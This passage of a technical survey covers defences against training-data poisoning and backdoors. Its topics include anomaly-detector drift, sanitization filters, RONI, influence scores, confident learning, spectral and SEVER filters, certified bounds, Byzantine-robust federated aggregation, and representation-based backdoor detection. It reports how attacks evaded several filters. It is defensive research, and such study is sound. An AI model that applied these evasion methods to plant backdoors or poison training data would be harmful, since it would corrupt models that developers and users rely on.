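The attacks described above leave traces that a security team can monitor. Each trace can also have an innocent cause, so it doesn't prove an attack, but it is a reason to investigate before retraining.

| Sign | How an attack could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's mean keeps moving in the same direction | Every poisoned point pushes it towards the planned attack | A sensor is drifting |
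| Many accepted events score just below the threshold | Points at the edge move the mean furthest | Users have adopted a new program |
| More events known to be good trigger alarms | The model has moved away from normal activity | Normal activity has changed |
| One source supplies a growing share of accepted events | The attacker needs a large share to move the mean far | A large customer has joined |
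| Traffic on one route becomes more variable each week | The attacker is adding chaff | Demand is seasonal |
| A retrained detector misses stored attacks that it used to catch | The model has learned to accept them | Someone has raised the threshold |

Comparing each model only with the previous one can miss slow corruption. Traffic that grows by 5% a week is 63% higher after ten weeks, although no single week looks unusual. Keeping a copy of a detector trained on verified data, and measuring how much each new model differs from it, is safer. When a legitimate change makes the copy outdated, someone should check the new data before training a replacement on it.

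The team should hold new data for a time before adding it to the training set. Meanwhile, they can train a candidate model on the new data and test it on two stored collections, one of verified normal events and one of known attacks. If the candidate raises too many false alarms or misses attacks that the current model catches, the team can keep the current model and examine the new data. The stored collections need protection from anyone who can write to the live logs.

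Limiting each source's share of the training data also helps. In Kloft and Laskov's tests, an attacker needed to control 5.5% of the traffic to get the exploit closest to the boundary accepted, so a 5% limit would have stopped a single source from doing it. But two sources working together could have exceeded 5.5%, and an attacker may control thousands of addresses, so the limit should apply to groups of related sources where the team can identify them.

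Kloft and Laskov also recommend keeping the radius fixed during automatic updates, because an attacker could otherwise manipulate both the radius and the mean. Operators can adjust the radius after reviewing alarms.

An attacker who can trigger enough false alarms can also exploit a rule that automatically stops retraining. The detector then no longer updates, so it becomes less accurate as normal activity changes. A person should review each stop promptly and decide whether to restore an earlier model, remove suspect data or resume training.

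## Filtering by features, labels and effect on the model

Unlike a live detector, a filter for training data can compare every example with all the others before the developer trains the model.

### The standard procedure

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe the usual way to filter a labelled dataset:

1. Fit an anomaly detector to the whole dataset, including any poison it contains.
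2. Score every example, and rank each class separately.
3. Remove the highest-scoring examples in each class, such as the top 5%.
4. Train the model on the rest.

If spam varies more than legitimate email, a single ranking would put mostly spam at the top. Separate rankings avoid this.

The procedure is based on the idea that a poisoned example has to differ from the clean data to change the model much. Its weak point is the first step, where the detector learns from contaminated data.

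### Five ways to score an example

Koh and colleagues tested five anomaly scores, and the same email can be anomalous by one score but normal by another. A spam filter, for instance, might use two features of each email. Legitimate emails centre on (0, 0) and spam on (4, 0), and both vary mostly along the first feature. A model trained on all the emails computes f(x) = x₁ − 2 and classifies an email as spam if f(x) > 0. The table gives the scores for two emails labelled "spam", A at (4, 3) and B at (1, 0).

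In the formulas, the label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate email. μ₊ and μ₋ are the centres (averages) of these two classes, and μ_y is the centre of the class with label y. The columns of V are the main directions of the data.

| Score | Formula | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the class centre | ‖x − μ_y‖ | 3 | 3 |
| Distance along the line between the centres | Absolute value of (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(x − μ_y) | 0 | 12 |
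| Training loss | max(0, 1 − y f(x)) | 0 | 2 |
| Distance from the main subspace | ‖x − VVᵀx‖ | 3 | 0 |
| Distance to the fifth nearest neighbour | Found by search | About 3 | Near 0 |

Email A is odd in a way unrelated to whether it is spam. For example, it might be very long. Email B looks like a legitimate email with the wrong label. Distance to the class centre can't distinguish between the two cases.

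The second and third scores single out B because they measure points only along the direction that separates the classes. The second score calculates this direction from the centres, and the third gets it from a model trained on the unfiltered data. The last two scores do not use the label, so they single out A and miss B. For the subspace score, Koh and colleagues kept enough directions to account for 95% of the data's total squared size.

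### Measuring an example's effect on the model

An attacker can change how a poisoned example looks. Li and colleagues, who developed the TraceGuard filter, note that attackers have repeatedly reduced the differences that filters measure without weakening their attacks. But a poison must affect the model to be useful to the attacker, so some filters measure that effect directly.

One of the first was Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), proposed in 2008 by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They tested it on SpamBayes, a free spam filter that scores emails by the words in them. For each new email, they drew 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random from the existing pool. They trained SpamBayes on the 20 emails with and without the new one, and counted how many more of the 50 it got wrong with the new email. They averaged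 this increase over five draws, and rejected the email if it clearly made the filter worse.

The test used a version of the spam-filter attack described earlier, in which each attack email contained a whole dictionary of ordinary words. RONI caught every attack email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam emails. Each attack email caused SpamBayes to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, while no ordinary spam email caused more than 4.4 extra mistakes. The experiment was small, and a single email has an unusually large effect when the training set has only 20 others.

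RONI failed against a more focused attack. The attacker tries to make the spam filter block one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contains words the message is likely to use. The target message isn't in the validation set, so the attack hardly changes accuracy there. Other targeted attacks can evade RONI for the same reason, and so can backdoors, unless the validation set happens to include the trigger.

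RONI also judges emails one at a time. Suppose each poisoned email lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, well within the range for harmless email. RONI would accept them all, but 200 of them could lower accuracy by around 10 points if their effects added up. The validation emails also have to be trustworthy, so Koh and colleagues class RONI as a defence that needs trusted data.

Finally, RONI is slow. With five draws per example, a dataset of a million examples requires at least five million training runs. That may be feasible for a model that only counts words, but not for a large neural network.

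Influence estimates avoid the retraining. For a model trained on n examples, removing an example z changes the validation loss by approximately

(1/n) gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which measures how that loss changes with each parameter, and g is the gradient of the validation loss. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves around the trained parameters. If the result is negative, removing z should lower the validation loss, so z is probably harmful.

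The same calculation without g estimates how the parameters would change. For example, suppose a model's only parameter is the average of 100 numbers. If 99 of them average 10 and the last is 110, the parameter is 11. The formula predicts that removing the last number would lower the parameter by 0.99, and the actual decrease is 1.

A developer can score every example this way after training only one model. However, the estimate assumes that training has found the minimum of a smooth loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. It also depends on the validation set, as RONI does. Attackers can use influence estimates too, as one of Koh and colleagues' attacks did to find the most damaging poisons.

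A related measure, self-influence, estimates how much an example's presence in the training data affects the model's loss on that same example, so it needs no validation set. Correctly labelled examples tend to have low self-influence because the model could have learned to classify them from similar examples. Mislabelled examples tend to have higher self-influence because the model usually can't learn a wrong label from similar examples.

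### Finding honest labelling mistakes

Accidental labelling errors should be easier to find than deliberate poisoning. One way to find them is to flag examples with a high training loss, but this becomes less effective if a neural network trains for long enough to memorise the wrong labels, because its loss on them falls.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured this on a set of CIFAR-10 photographs that people had relabelled, with about 40% of the labels wrong. After two passes through the data, the loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.98. After 40 passes, the model had memorised 99% of the wrong labels, and the AUROC had fallen to 0.76 for the loss and 0.75 for self-influence. TracIn, which adds up self-influence over checkpoints saved during training, still reached 0.93, but developers don't always keep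 checkpoints.

Confident learning avoids memorisation by scoring each example with a model that never trained on it:

1. Split the data into parts. For each part, train a model on the others and use it to predict class probabilities for the examples in that part.
2. For each class, average the probability that the models give to that class over all the examples with its label. This average is the class's threshold.
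3. Flag an example if the probability of some other class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, the most probable one is the suggested correction.

Suppose a model gives pictures labelled "dog" an average dog probability of 0.9, and pictures labelled "cat" an average cat probability of 0.6. A picture labelled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.65 is then probably a cat, because 0.65 is above the average for cats. Separate thresholds for each class are useful because models are more confident about some classes than others.

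Li, Fan and colleagues tested confident learning on 11 sets of image labels that contained errors. On average, its AUROC was 0.969 and its precision was 85%. The number of examples it flagged was 93% of the number of wrong labels, which implies a recall of roughly 80%. It did worse when the researchers changed labels only to similar classes, with an AUROC of 0.69 and a precision of 56% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

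*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports much poorer results on real errors. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters, memos and invoices. Larson and Leach reviewed the labels and judged 11.8% of those on the 40,000 test pages to be wrong or doubtful. They then applied confident learning with 11 models. It found only 10.5% of these labels with the most accurate model and at most 22.8% with any of the others, with a precision of 40% to 57%.

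A likely reason is that many of the errors are consistent. For example, Larson and Leach changed 3,253 labels from "letter" to "memo". A model trained on thousands of memos labelled "letter" will learn to classify such pages as letters, and its predictions will match the wrong labels on the test pages. About 35% of the test pages also have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, which may have the same wrong label.

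A backdoor can produce the same kind of consistency. If 1,000 images share a trigger and a false label, the models in confident learning can learn the association from the other parts of the data and predict the false label. Clean-label poisons are likely to pass too. Confident learning is useful for cleaning up scattered mistakes but is a weak defence against poisoning.

Li, Fan and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation and works on a model that has already memorised its wrong labels. If the model gives probability p to an example's label, the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − p, so it shrinks towards zero as the model memorises the label. The method takes the absolute value of each number in the gradient and divides by their sum, which cancels the factor 1 − p. The resulting pattern shows which parameters the example would change most. The method compares this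 pattern with the average pattern of each class, temporarily gives the example the label of the closest other class, and flags the example if the new label fits better.

| | Confident learning | Gradient patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Four more models | None |
| Time | About 23 minutes | 14 seconds for 5,000 images |
| Mean AUROC | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| Precision | 85% | 94% |
| Examples flagged, relative to the number of wrong labels | 93% | 74% |
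| Accuracy after removing suspect examples and retraining | 90.3% | 90.2% |

Removing the examples with the highest loss instead gave an accuracy of 85.8%. The gradient method mostly misses labels that are easy to confuse. On one set of human labels for CIFAR-100, it found 54% of the errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between related ones.

Precision falls when label errors are rare, as it does in intrusion detection when attacks are rare. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) also notes this problem. Confident learning flagged 4.6% of CIFAR-100 as mislabeled when all the labels were correct. At that rate, its precision on 100,000 examples with 100 wrong labels would be at most about 2%.

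### Testing the filters against an attacker who knows them

Koh and colleagues tested their five filters against attacks designed to get past them. The defender removed the highest-scoring 5% of each class and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a model that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The attacker tried to reduce the model's overall accuracy by adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean training set, and could choose both their features and labels.

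The attack was close to white-box, since the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data, and the training procedure and its settings. The attacker did not need to know which of the five filters the defender would use, because the attacks were meant to get past all of them.

Earlier attacks did poorly on Enron, a collection of emails for training spam classifiers. Without poison, the model misclassified about 3% of test emails. Flipping labels alone raised this error rate by only about 2 percentage points. Two stronger attacks, adapted to account for some of the filters, raised it to no more than about 10%.

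The new attacks did much more damage. The table gives the highest error that any of them achieved against whichever filter worked best.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | About 8% |
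| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Little change |

On Enron, 3% is only about 124 emails. One attack also needed little computing power, taking 27 seconds on two processor cores to find poisoned examples that raised the error to 17%.

The handwritten digits were much harder to attack. Earlier work had proved that the two filters based on class centres limit the possible damage on that dataset. Koh and colleagues suggest that Enron and IMDB are more vulnerable because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate, but they regard the question as open.

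### Why the filters failed

A few coordinated points can easily skew the results of three of the filters. Because of masking, the nearest-neighbour filter accepts any group of six near-identical examples. The subspace filter can treat the direction of a cluster of poisons as one of the main directions of the data. The loss filter trains its model on the poisoned data, and the model is more likely to fit a cluster than a single stray point; once it fits the poisons, their loss is low.

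Bunching the poisons together doesn't put the attacker at a disadvantage in these tests. Koh and colleagues prove that for a two-class SVM, copies of two distinct examples, one in each class, can do anything the same number of scattered poisons could. The proof assumes that the filter accepts a fixed, convex region of each class, one without dents or holes. The copies don't have to be exact, so removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem.

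The two filters based on class centres are harder to manipulate, since 3% of the data can't move a centre far, but they are too coarse. Suppose each of Enron's 5,116 features varied independently with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean email would then be about √5,116, or 72, from its class centre, because thousands of small differences add up. A poisoned email could be the same distance away in a single direction, where clean emails rarely go beyond 2 or 3. It would pass the distance filter and still have a large effect on the model. The other filter measures distance along the line between the centres, so it limits this only in that direction.

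The coarse filters still helped. Without the distance filter, an attacker could place a poisoned point arbitrarily far away and change the model as much as they liked. The filter along the line between the centres reduced the damage by a few percentage points on each dataset. The nearest-neighbour and subspace filters added almost nothing.

A better detector may not be enough to fix this. Koh and colleagues point out that for some kinds of data, including a bell curve in many dimensions, an attacker can still shift the data's averages substantially even when the defender has a perfect model of the clean data. They conclude that anomaly detectors are better suited to independent errors, such as random noise, than to poisons an attacker has placed together.

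The attacks were less effective when the attacker was wrong about how the defender would train the model. Koh and colleagues tested a defender who used a different loss function than the attacker expected, and separately one who made a single quick pass through the data instead of training fully. The loss filter reduced the damage significantly, but four other filters did no better than before. Defenders therefore have a reason to keep their training settings private, although an attacker can compensate by choosing poisons with a larger safety margin.

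### Stronger regularization can increase the damage

Regularization is a standard way to stop a model from depending too heavily on individual examples. The developer adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the training loss, where θ is the list of model parameters. A larger λ keeps the parameters smaller and limits how much any one example can change them, so regularization looks like a natural defence against poisoning.

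Koh and colleagues varied λ from 0.009 to 0.9 on Enron, with poisons designed for a λ of 0.09. With the class-distance filter in place, the error generally rose as λ increased. The poisons were the same each time and the filter doesn't depend on the trained model, so the difference came from training. They argue that a strongly regularized model is less able to fit both the poisons and the clean data, so it compromises between them and makes more mistakes on clean emails.

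Weaker regularization helped against some attacks but not others. At the lowest setting, the error from one attack fell below 10%, but the most effective attack still caused an error of 22%. Stronger regularization, however, sometimes helped the loss filter catch poisons it had missed before. A developer who relies on a distance filter might therefore choose weaker regularization than usual, but should test that choice against several attacks.

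### Evidence beyond linear models

The attacks rely on predicting the parameters that training will produce. This is possible for linear SVMs, but a neural network can end up with different parameters each time it is trained. Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on neural networks.

Other kinds of attack have since got past filters and similar defences in other settings. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors that learn from labels supplied by antivirus software. The attack exploits cases where the software and the detector disagree. With labels from 13 antivirus products and no defence, it succeeded 92% of the time on average. Existing poisoning defences lowered the success rate in a few cases, but it changed little for most combinations of detector and defence.

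## Filters with mathematical guarantees

In Koh and colleagues' tests, placing poisoned points close together helped them get past several filters. But a cluster that shifts the data's average also raises the variance in one direction, and a filter can look for that increase. Filters built on this idea have proven limits on the damage any attack can do, as long as the clean data meet certain conditions.

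### The contamination model

Most of the proofs concern estimating the mean of the clean data from a dataset that contains poison, which is a simpler task than training a model. The results carry over to training because training relies on averages too.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe a strong version of the attacker. The attacker inspects n points drawn from the clean distribution P⁺ and replaces up to εn of them with any points they like. The defender receives the altered dataset without knowing which points are new. In the weaker mixture model, (1 − ε)P⁺ + εP⁻, the attacker chooses P⁻ but can't see the clean points first or delete any of them. Deletion alone can do harm, since removing the highest values lowers the mean.

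The spread of the clean data must also be limited. A common assumption is that their variance is at most σ² in every direction, where the variance in the direction of a unit vector v is the variance of v·x. Without some limit like this, a few legitimate points could lie so far out that they largely determine the mean, and an attacker could replace those points.

Even with this assumption, some error is unavoidable. Suppose σ = 1, ε = 1%, and a dataset has 99% of its points at 0 and 1% at 10. The variance is 0.99, so every point could be clean, and the true mean would be 0.1. But the points at 10 could be poison, and then the true mean would be 0. No algorithm can tell which is right, however much data it has. In general, the unavoidable error is proportional to σ√ε.

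### Why distance fails in high dimensions

Suppose the clean data follow a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Small deviations add up, as in the Enron example, so a typical clean point is about √10,000, or 100, from the centre. Nearly all clean points are between 98 and 102 from it.

An attacker now puts 5% of the data at a single location 100 units from the centre. A distance check can't distinguish the poisoned points from clean ones, but they move the mean by 0.05 × 100 = 5. With 200,000 points, chance alone would move it by about 0.2.

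Taking the median of each coordinate doesn't help. If the poisoned point has the value 1 in all 10,000 coordinates, each median moves by 0.066, which puts the overall estimate 6.6 from the true centre, farther away than the ordinary mean.

The variance reveals the attack. In the direction of the poisons, it is

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε(1 − ε) × 100² = 0.95 + 475 ≈ 476

The first term is the spread of the clean points, and the second comes from the gap between the two groups. In every direction perpendicular to this one, the variance is still about 1.

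The attacker could avoid creating this peak by scattering the poisons at distance 100 in random directions. The poisons would then look just like clean points, but their effects on the mean would mostly cancel out. With 10,000 poisons among 200,000 points, the mean would move by only about 0.05. A filter that protects the mean therefore only has to find the poisons that push in a common direction.

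### The iterative spectral filter

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced a filter based on this observation. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, reduced the amount of data it needs and tested it. One version works as follows:

1. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix of the current data.
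2. Find the direction v in which the variance is greatest. This is the matrix's top eigenvector, which gives the method the name "spectral".
3. If the variance along v is no larger than clean data could produce, stop and return μ.
4. Otherwise, score each point by (v·(x − μ))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Pick a random cutoff between 0 and the highest score, remove every point that scores at or above it, and return to step 1.

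In the example, the poisoned points have shifted the mean 5 units towards them. Clean points therefore score around 25, and poisoned points score 95², or 9,025. The random cutoff has about a 99% chance of falling between the two groups. If it does, the first round removes all the poisoned points and no clean ones, the variance drops to about 1, and the filter stops. An attack that shifts the mean in several directions may take several rounds to remove.

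If the defender knows that the clean data follow a bell curve, step 5 doesn't need a random cutoff. The filter can look for a distance beyond which there are far more points than a bell curve would produce, and remove the points past it.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that the mean is nearly right when the filter stops. To move the mean by δ, poisons that make up a share ε of the data must lie δ/ε from the true mean on average, measured in the direction of the shift. This adds at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. If the filter stops when the excess variance is at most λ, then δ can't be much more than √(ελ). Diakonikolas and colleagues stop the filter at a variance of 9 when σ = 1. In the example, the attacker would have to put the bunch within 13 of the centre, which would move the mean by only 0.65.

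The second part shows that the filter doesn't discard too much good data. When the variance is far above its limit, the clean points can't account for the excess, so the poisoned points must make up most of the total score. A point's chance of scoring above the random cutoff, and so being removed, is proportional to its score. On average, each round therefore removes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones. Since there are at most εn poisoned points, the total number of clean points lost is likely to be a small multiple of εn.

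Together, these arguments show that with high probability, the error is at most a constant times σ√ε. This bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions. If the clean data have tails no heavier than a bell curve's and variance 1 in every direction, the bound improves to a constant times ε√log(1/ε). At ε = 5%, ignoring the constants, the bound falls from 0.22 to 0.09.

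Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on simulated data with 100 to 400 features and 10% poison. Its error was almost the same as that of averaging the clean points alone, while the error from removing distant points grew with the number of features. However, the thresholds from the theory were so conservative that in many realistic cases the filter removed nothing. The researchers found it useful to adjust the cutoff until the filter removed between 0.5 and 1.5 times the contamination rate, which requires a rough estimate of that rate.

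### When the clean data break the assumption

Real data often vary much more in a few directions than in the rest. Suppose the clean data have a standard deviation of 20 in one direction and 1 in all the others. If the defender sets σ = 1, the filter will treat the natural variation as an attack and keep removing good points from both ends. If the defender sets σ = 20, the filter will leave the good points alone, but the bound becomes 20 × √0.05, or about 4.5 before the constant, which is hardly better than the error of 5 with no filter.

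A defender who knows the clean covariance matrix can rescale the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction. But estimating that matrix takes either a lot of trusted data or a robust method that makes stronger assumptions.

Small legitimate groups can also look like an attack. Diakonikolas and colleagues worked with genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, which forms a rough map of Europe when plotted along its two main directions of variation. When they added artificial noise, the map disappeared, and a related filter for covariance matrices mostly restored it. But the filter also removed some real data, particularly for people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey, so the researchers thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers, though a geneticist studying Turkey would probably want to keep them.

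### Applying the filter to gradients

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, extend the filter from estimating means to training models. An ordinary training run ends when the average gradient of the loss is close to zero. To change the final model, the poisons have to shift that average, so the defender can look for a group of examples whose gradients are large and point the same way. The method, SEVER, has four steps:

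1. Train the model on the current data in the usual way.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each example, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most, and score each example by its squared length in that direction.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, and repeat from step 1.

Because SEVER uses gradients, it ignores oddities that don't affect the model. Email A, the unusually long spam email in the earlier example, had a training loss of 0. Its gradient is also 0, so SEVER wouldn't flag it for its length.

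The guarantee requires the gradients of the clean examples to have variance of at most σ² in every direction, whatever the model's parameters. SEVER then finds parameters at which the average gradient on clean data has size at most a constant times σ√ε, plus any error from incomplete training. For a convex loss, where training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, this means the model is close to the best available. The guarantee is less useful for neural networks, which can have a small gradient and still perform poorly.

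Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version that removes a fixed share of the data in each of a few rounds. On a drug-activity dataset with 10% poison, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences. The error without poison was 1.23. Most of the other defences did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly discarded good data.

The SEVER paper also reports a test on the Enron emails, using an attack that Koh and colleagues developed to get past ordinary filters. With 1% poison, SEVER's highest error under any version of the attack was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences. Without poison, the error was 3%.

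With 3% poison, two rounds of filtering with SEVER kept the error at or below 7% in 42 of 48 attacks, but it reached 13.5% in one of the other six. In those six, the first model classified some of the poisoned points correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter missed them. After SEVER removed the other poisoned points, the retrained model misclassified the remaining ones and their scores rose. A third round brought the error down to 7.4% or less in all six.

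These results are much better than those of ordinary filters, but the defender had an advantage because the researchers used the true contamination rate to set the number of examples to remove. On Enron, they also chose the attacks that hurt SEVER most from an existing collection, which is a weaker test than designing an attack against SEVER. In the drug experiment, they tuned the attack to raise SEVER's error, but the error stayed fairly low.

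The theory also doesn't cover the Enron results, because the proofs require at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the number of features and ε is the poisoned fraction. For 5,116 features and 3% poison, that is about 170,000 emails, but the training set has 4,137. SEVER is also hard to apply to large models, since it retrains the model in every round and each example's gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Spectral Signatures, a related method that needs less computation, applies a similar test to a model's internal representations to look for backdoors.

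### Certifying a filter on a particular dataset

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives a numerical bound on the damage to expect from poisoning on a given dataset, which a developer can't get from a bound with an unspecified constant. The method applies to a filter followed by training with a convex loss, such as that of a linear SVM. It assumes the attacker can add up to εn examples to n clean ones.

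Let F be the set of all examples the filter would accept. For any model θ, define

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any example in F)

The second term is the most that the poisoned examples can add to the loss of θ. They add this much if the attacker puts them all at the accepted example where θ has the highest loss. Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss can't exceed U(θ) for any θ, and neither can its loss on the clean data alone.

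For example, suppose some model has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any example the filter accepts. With 3% poison, U(θ) is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. No attack of that size can push the trained model's average loss on the clean data above 0.11.

An algorithm searches for the θ with the lowest U(θ), which gives the tightest limit. It alternates between finding the worst accepted example for the current model and adjusting the model to reduce the loss on the clean data and that example. The examples it finds also form an attack. On two image datasets, this attack did almost as much damage as the limit allowed, so the limit was close to the true worst case.

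The certificate assumes that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data, and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter much to the model. The calculation also needs a clean dataset, so it can help a developer choose a filter but can't certify a dataset that may already contain poison.

### Fixed rules and rules fitted to poisoned data

Steinhardt and colleagues used the certificate to study the two centre-based filters applied together. They first assumed that the defender knows the true class centres, so the attacker can't influence the filtering rule. They then had the defender estimate the centres from the poisoned data, as a real defender without a trusted set would have to. The table gives the results when the attacker adds poison equal to 30% of the clean data.

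| | Handwritten 1s and 7s | Photographs of dogs and fish |
|---|---|---|
| Error without poison | 1% | 1% |
| Certified limit on the error, true centres | 7% | 10% |
| Highest error in tests, true centres | At most 4% | At most 4% |
| Highest error in tests, estimated centres | 40% | 22% |

When the centres are estimated, poisoned examples pull a centre towards themselves and turn the line between the two centres. One of the filters measures distance along that line, so the region it accepts turns too, and the attacker can then plant examples far outside the original region. This takes a lot of poison, and the researchers could still certify both datasets as safe when the attacker added 5% or less.

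A fixed rule prevents this manipulation. A developer might accept only documents made up of words on an approved list, or compute the class centres from a trusted set. But a fixed rule can still be too loose. On the IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even though the defender knew the true centres, so estimating them with a spectral filter would not have been enough to protect this dataset. Most of the reviews' features are irrelevant to the classification, which gives the attacker many ways to construct poison that the rule accepts.

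### Combining updates from many devices

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Each device uses its own data to compute an update, such as a gradient, and sends it to a server, which averages the updates and applies the result to the model. Because the server never receives the data, it has to filter the updates instead. It must again estimate the mean of the honest points when some are malicious, with each update treated as a point.

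Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no fixed weighting of the updates, including a plain average, can tolerate even one malicious device.

One alternative is the trimmed mean, in which the server drops a set share of the highest and lowest values for each parameter separately and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses this method and the median. Both have the high-dimensional problem described above. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), their error can reach the order of σ√(εd) if the honest updates are only known to have bounded variance. For a model with a million parameters, that is 1,000 times the best achievable error.

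Blanchard and colleagues' own method, Krum, compares whole updates. With n devices, of which up to f are malicious, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others and uses only the update with the lowest score. Suppose seven devices send 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 9 and 9, and the last two are malicious. Each update is then scored against its three nearest others. For a malicious update, these are the other 9, the 3 and a 2, so it scores 0 + 36 + 49 = 85. No honest update scores above 6. As with nearest-neighbour detectors, this works because the number of neighbours is larger than the malicious group. The guarantee requires n to be at least 2f + 3.

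Krum uses only one update and wastes the rest, so practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. They measure the worst possible squared error as a multiple of the honest updates' average squared distance from their own mean. With 100 devices, 10 of them malicious, their formulas put this multiple between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum when it averages 90 updates. However, the average squared distance adds up the variation in every parameter, so even a small multiple can allow a large error in a large model.

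Spectral filters have much tighter bounds, but until recently they were too slow for models with many parameters. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called RandEigen, whose running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates times the number of parameters. With more than 8,000 parameters, it was over 300 times faster than the earlier filter. It also requires no estimate of the clean variance, because it stops when the largest variance stabilizes instead of when it falls below a preset threshold. RandEigen countered all ten attacks in the tests, and it reduced accuracy by at most 2 percentage points when there was no attack. One of the ten was HiDRA, from *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023), which had made the errors of two earlier methods grow with the number of dimensions,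 even though both methods were supposed to prevent this.

Small groups of devices are harder to protect. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested a group of four in which two were malicious and worked together. With four values, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest and averages the middle two, which gives the median. Both methods therefore did equally badly, no better than no defence. Krum withstood the attack, although its guarantee would require at least seven devices, and its results against some other attacks varied widely between runs.

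Krum can also fail when honest devices hold very different data, because honest updates then lie far apart and look anomalous. *SpectralKrum* (2025) reports that models trained with Krum averaged only 26% to 28% accuracy across attacks, lower than models trained using the median of each parameter.

All these methods limit how far malicious devices can move the average in a single round. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might shift each update only slightly and still achieve its goal by the end of training. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) warn in *SCRUB-FL* that backdoors can build up this way over many rounds, and propose removing them from the finished model instead.

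## Filters that use a model's internal representations

A spectral filter looks for poisons that shift the data's average in a common direction. A backdoor trigger hardly shifts the average of raw images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a one-pixel trigger changes only three of them, while two ordinary pictures of birds differ in almost all of them. But a model trained on the poisoned images has to learn that the pixel matters. Many filters therefore examine the model's representations of the images, usually from one of its last layers.

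### Why a backdoor stands out inside a model

Suppose an attacker adds a coloured pixel to pictures of planes and labels them "bird". The rest of each picture still looks like a plane, so the model can predict "bird" only if it responds to the pixel strongly enough to outweigh everything else. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) argues that training amplifies the trigger (here, the pixel) for this reason. Since every poisoned picture contains the trigger, the amplified signal moves their internal representations in the same direction, away from those of real birds.

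Poisoned images also retain features of their true class. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) points out that the model labels both a real bird and a poisoned plane as birds, but for different reasons. It detects bird features in the first image, and plane features plus the trigger in the second.

Chen and colleagues tested an algorithm that splits each class into two groups to find poisoned examples, using handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. Splitting by raw pixels gave an F1 score of 15.8%, compared with 99.96% for splitting by the representations in the model's last hidden layer.

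The drawback is that the developer has to train one model on the poisoned data to obtain the representations, then train another on the data the filter keeps. The first model contains the backdoor, so it is useful only for filtering. Training twice is practical for a small image classifier, but for a large language model it takes a very large amount of extra compute.

Chen and colleagues tried a repair that needs less computation, in which the developer gives the detected poisons their correct labels and continues training the first model on them. On the handwritten digits, this took 14 passes through the relabelled images, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. The model's error on a mixture of clean and triggered images fell from about a third to at most 1.6% in each class. The repair depends on the filter finding the poisons and the developer knowing their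 correct labels.

### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues applies one round of spectral filtering to each class:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
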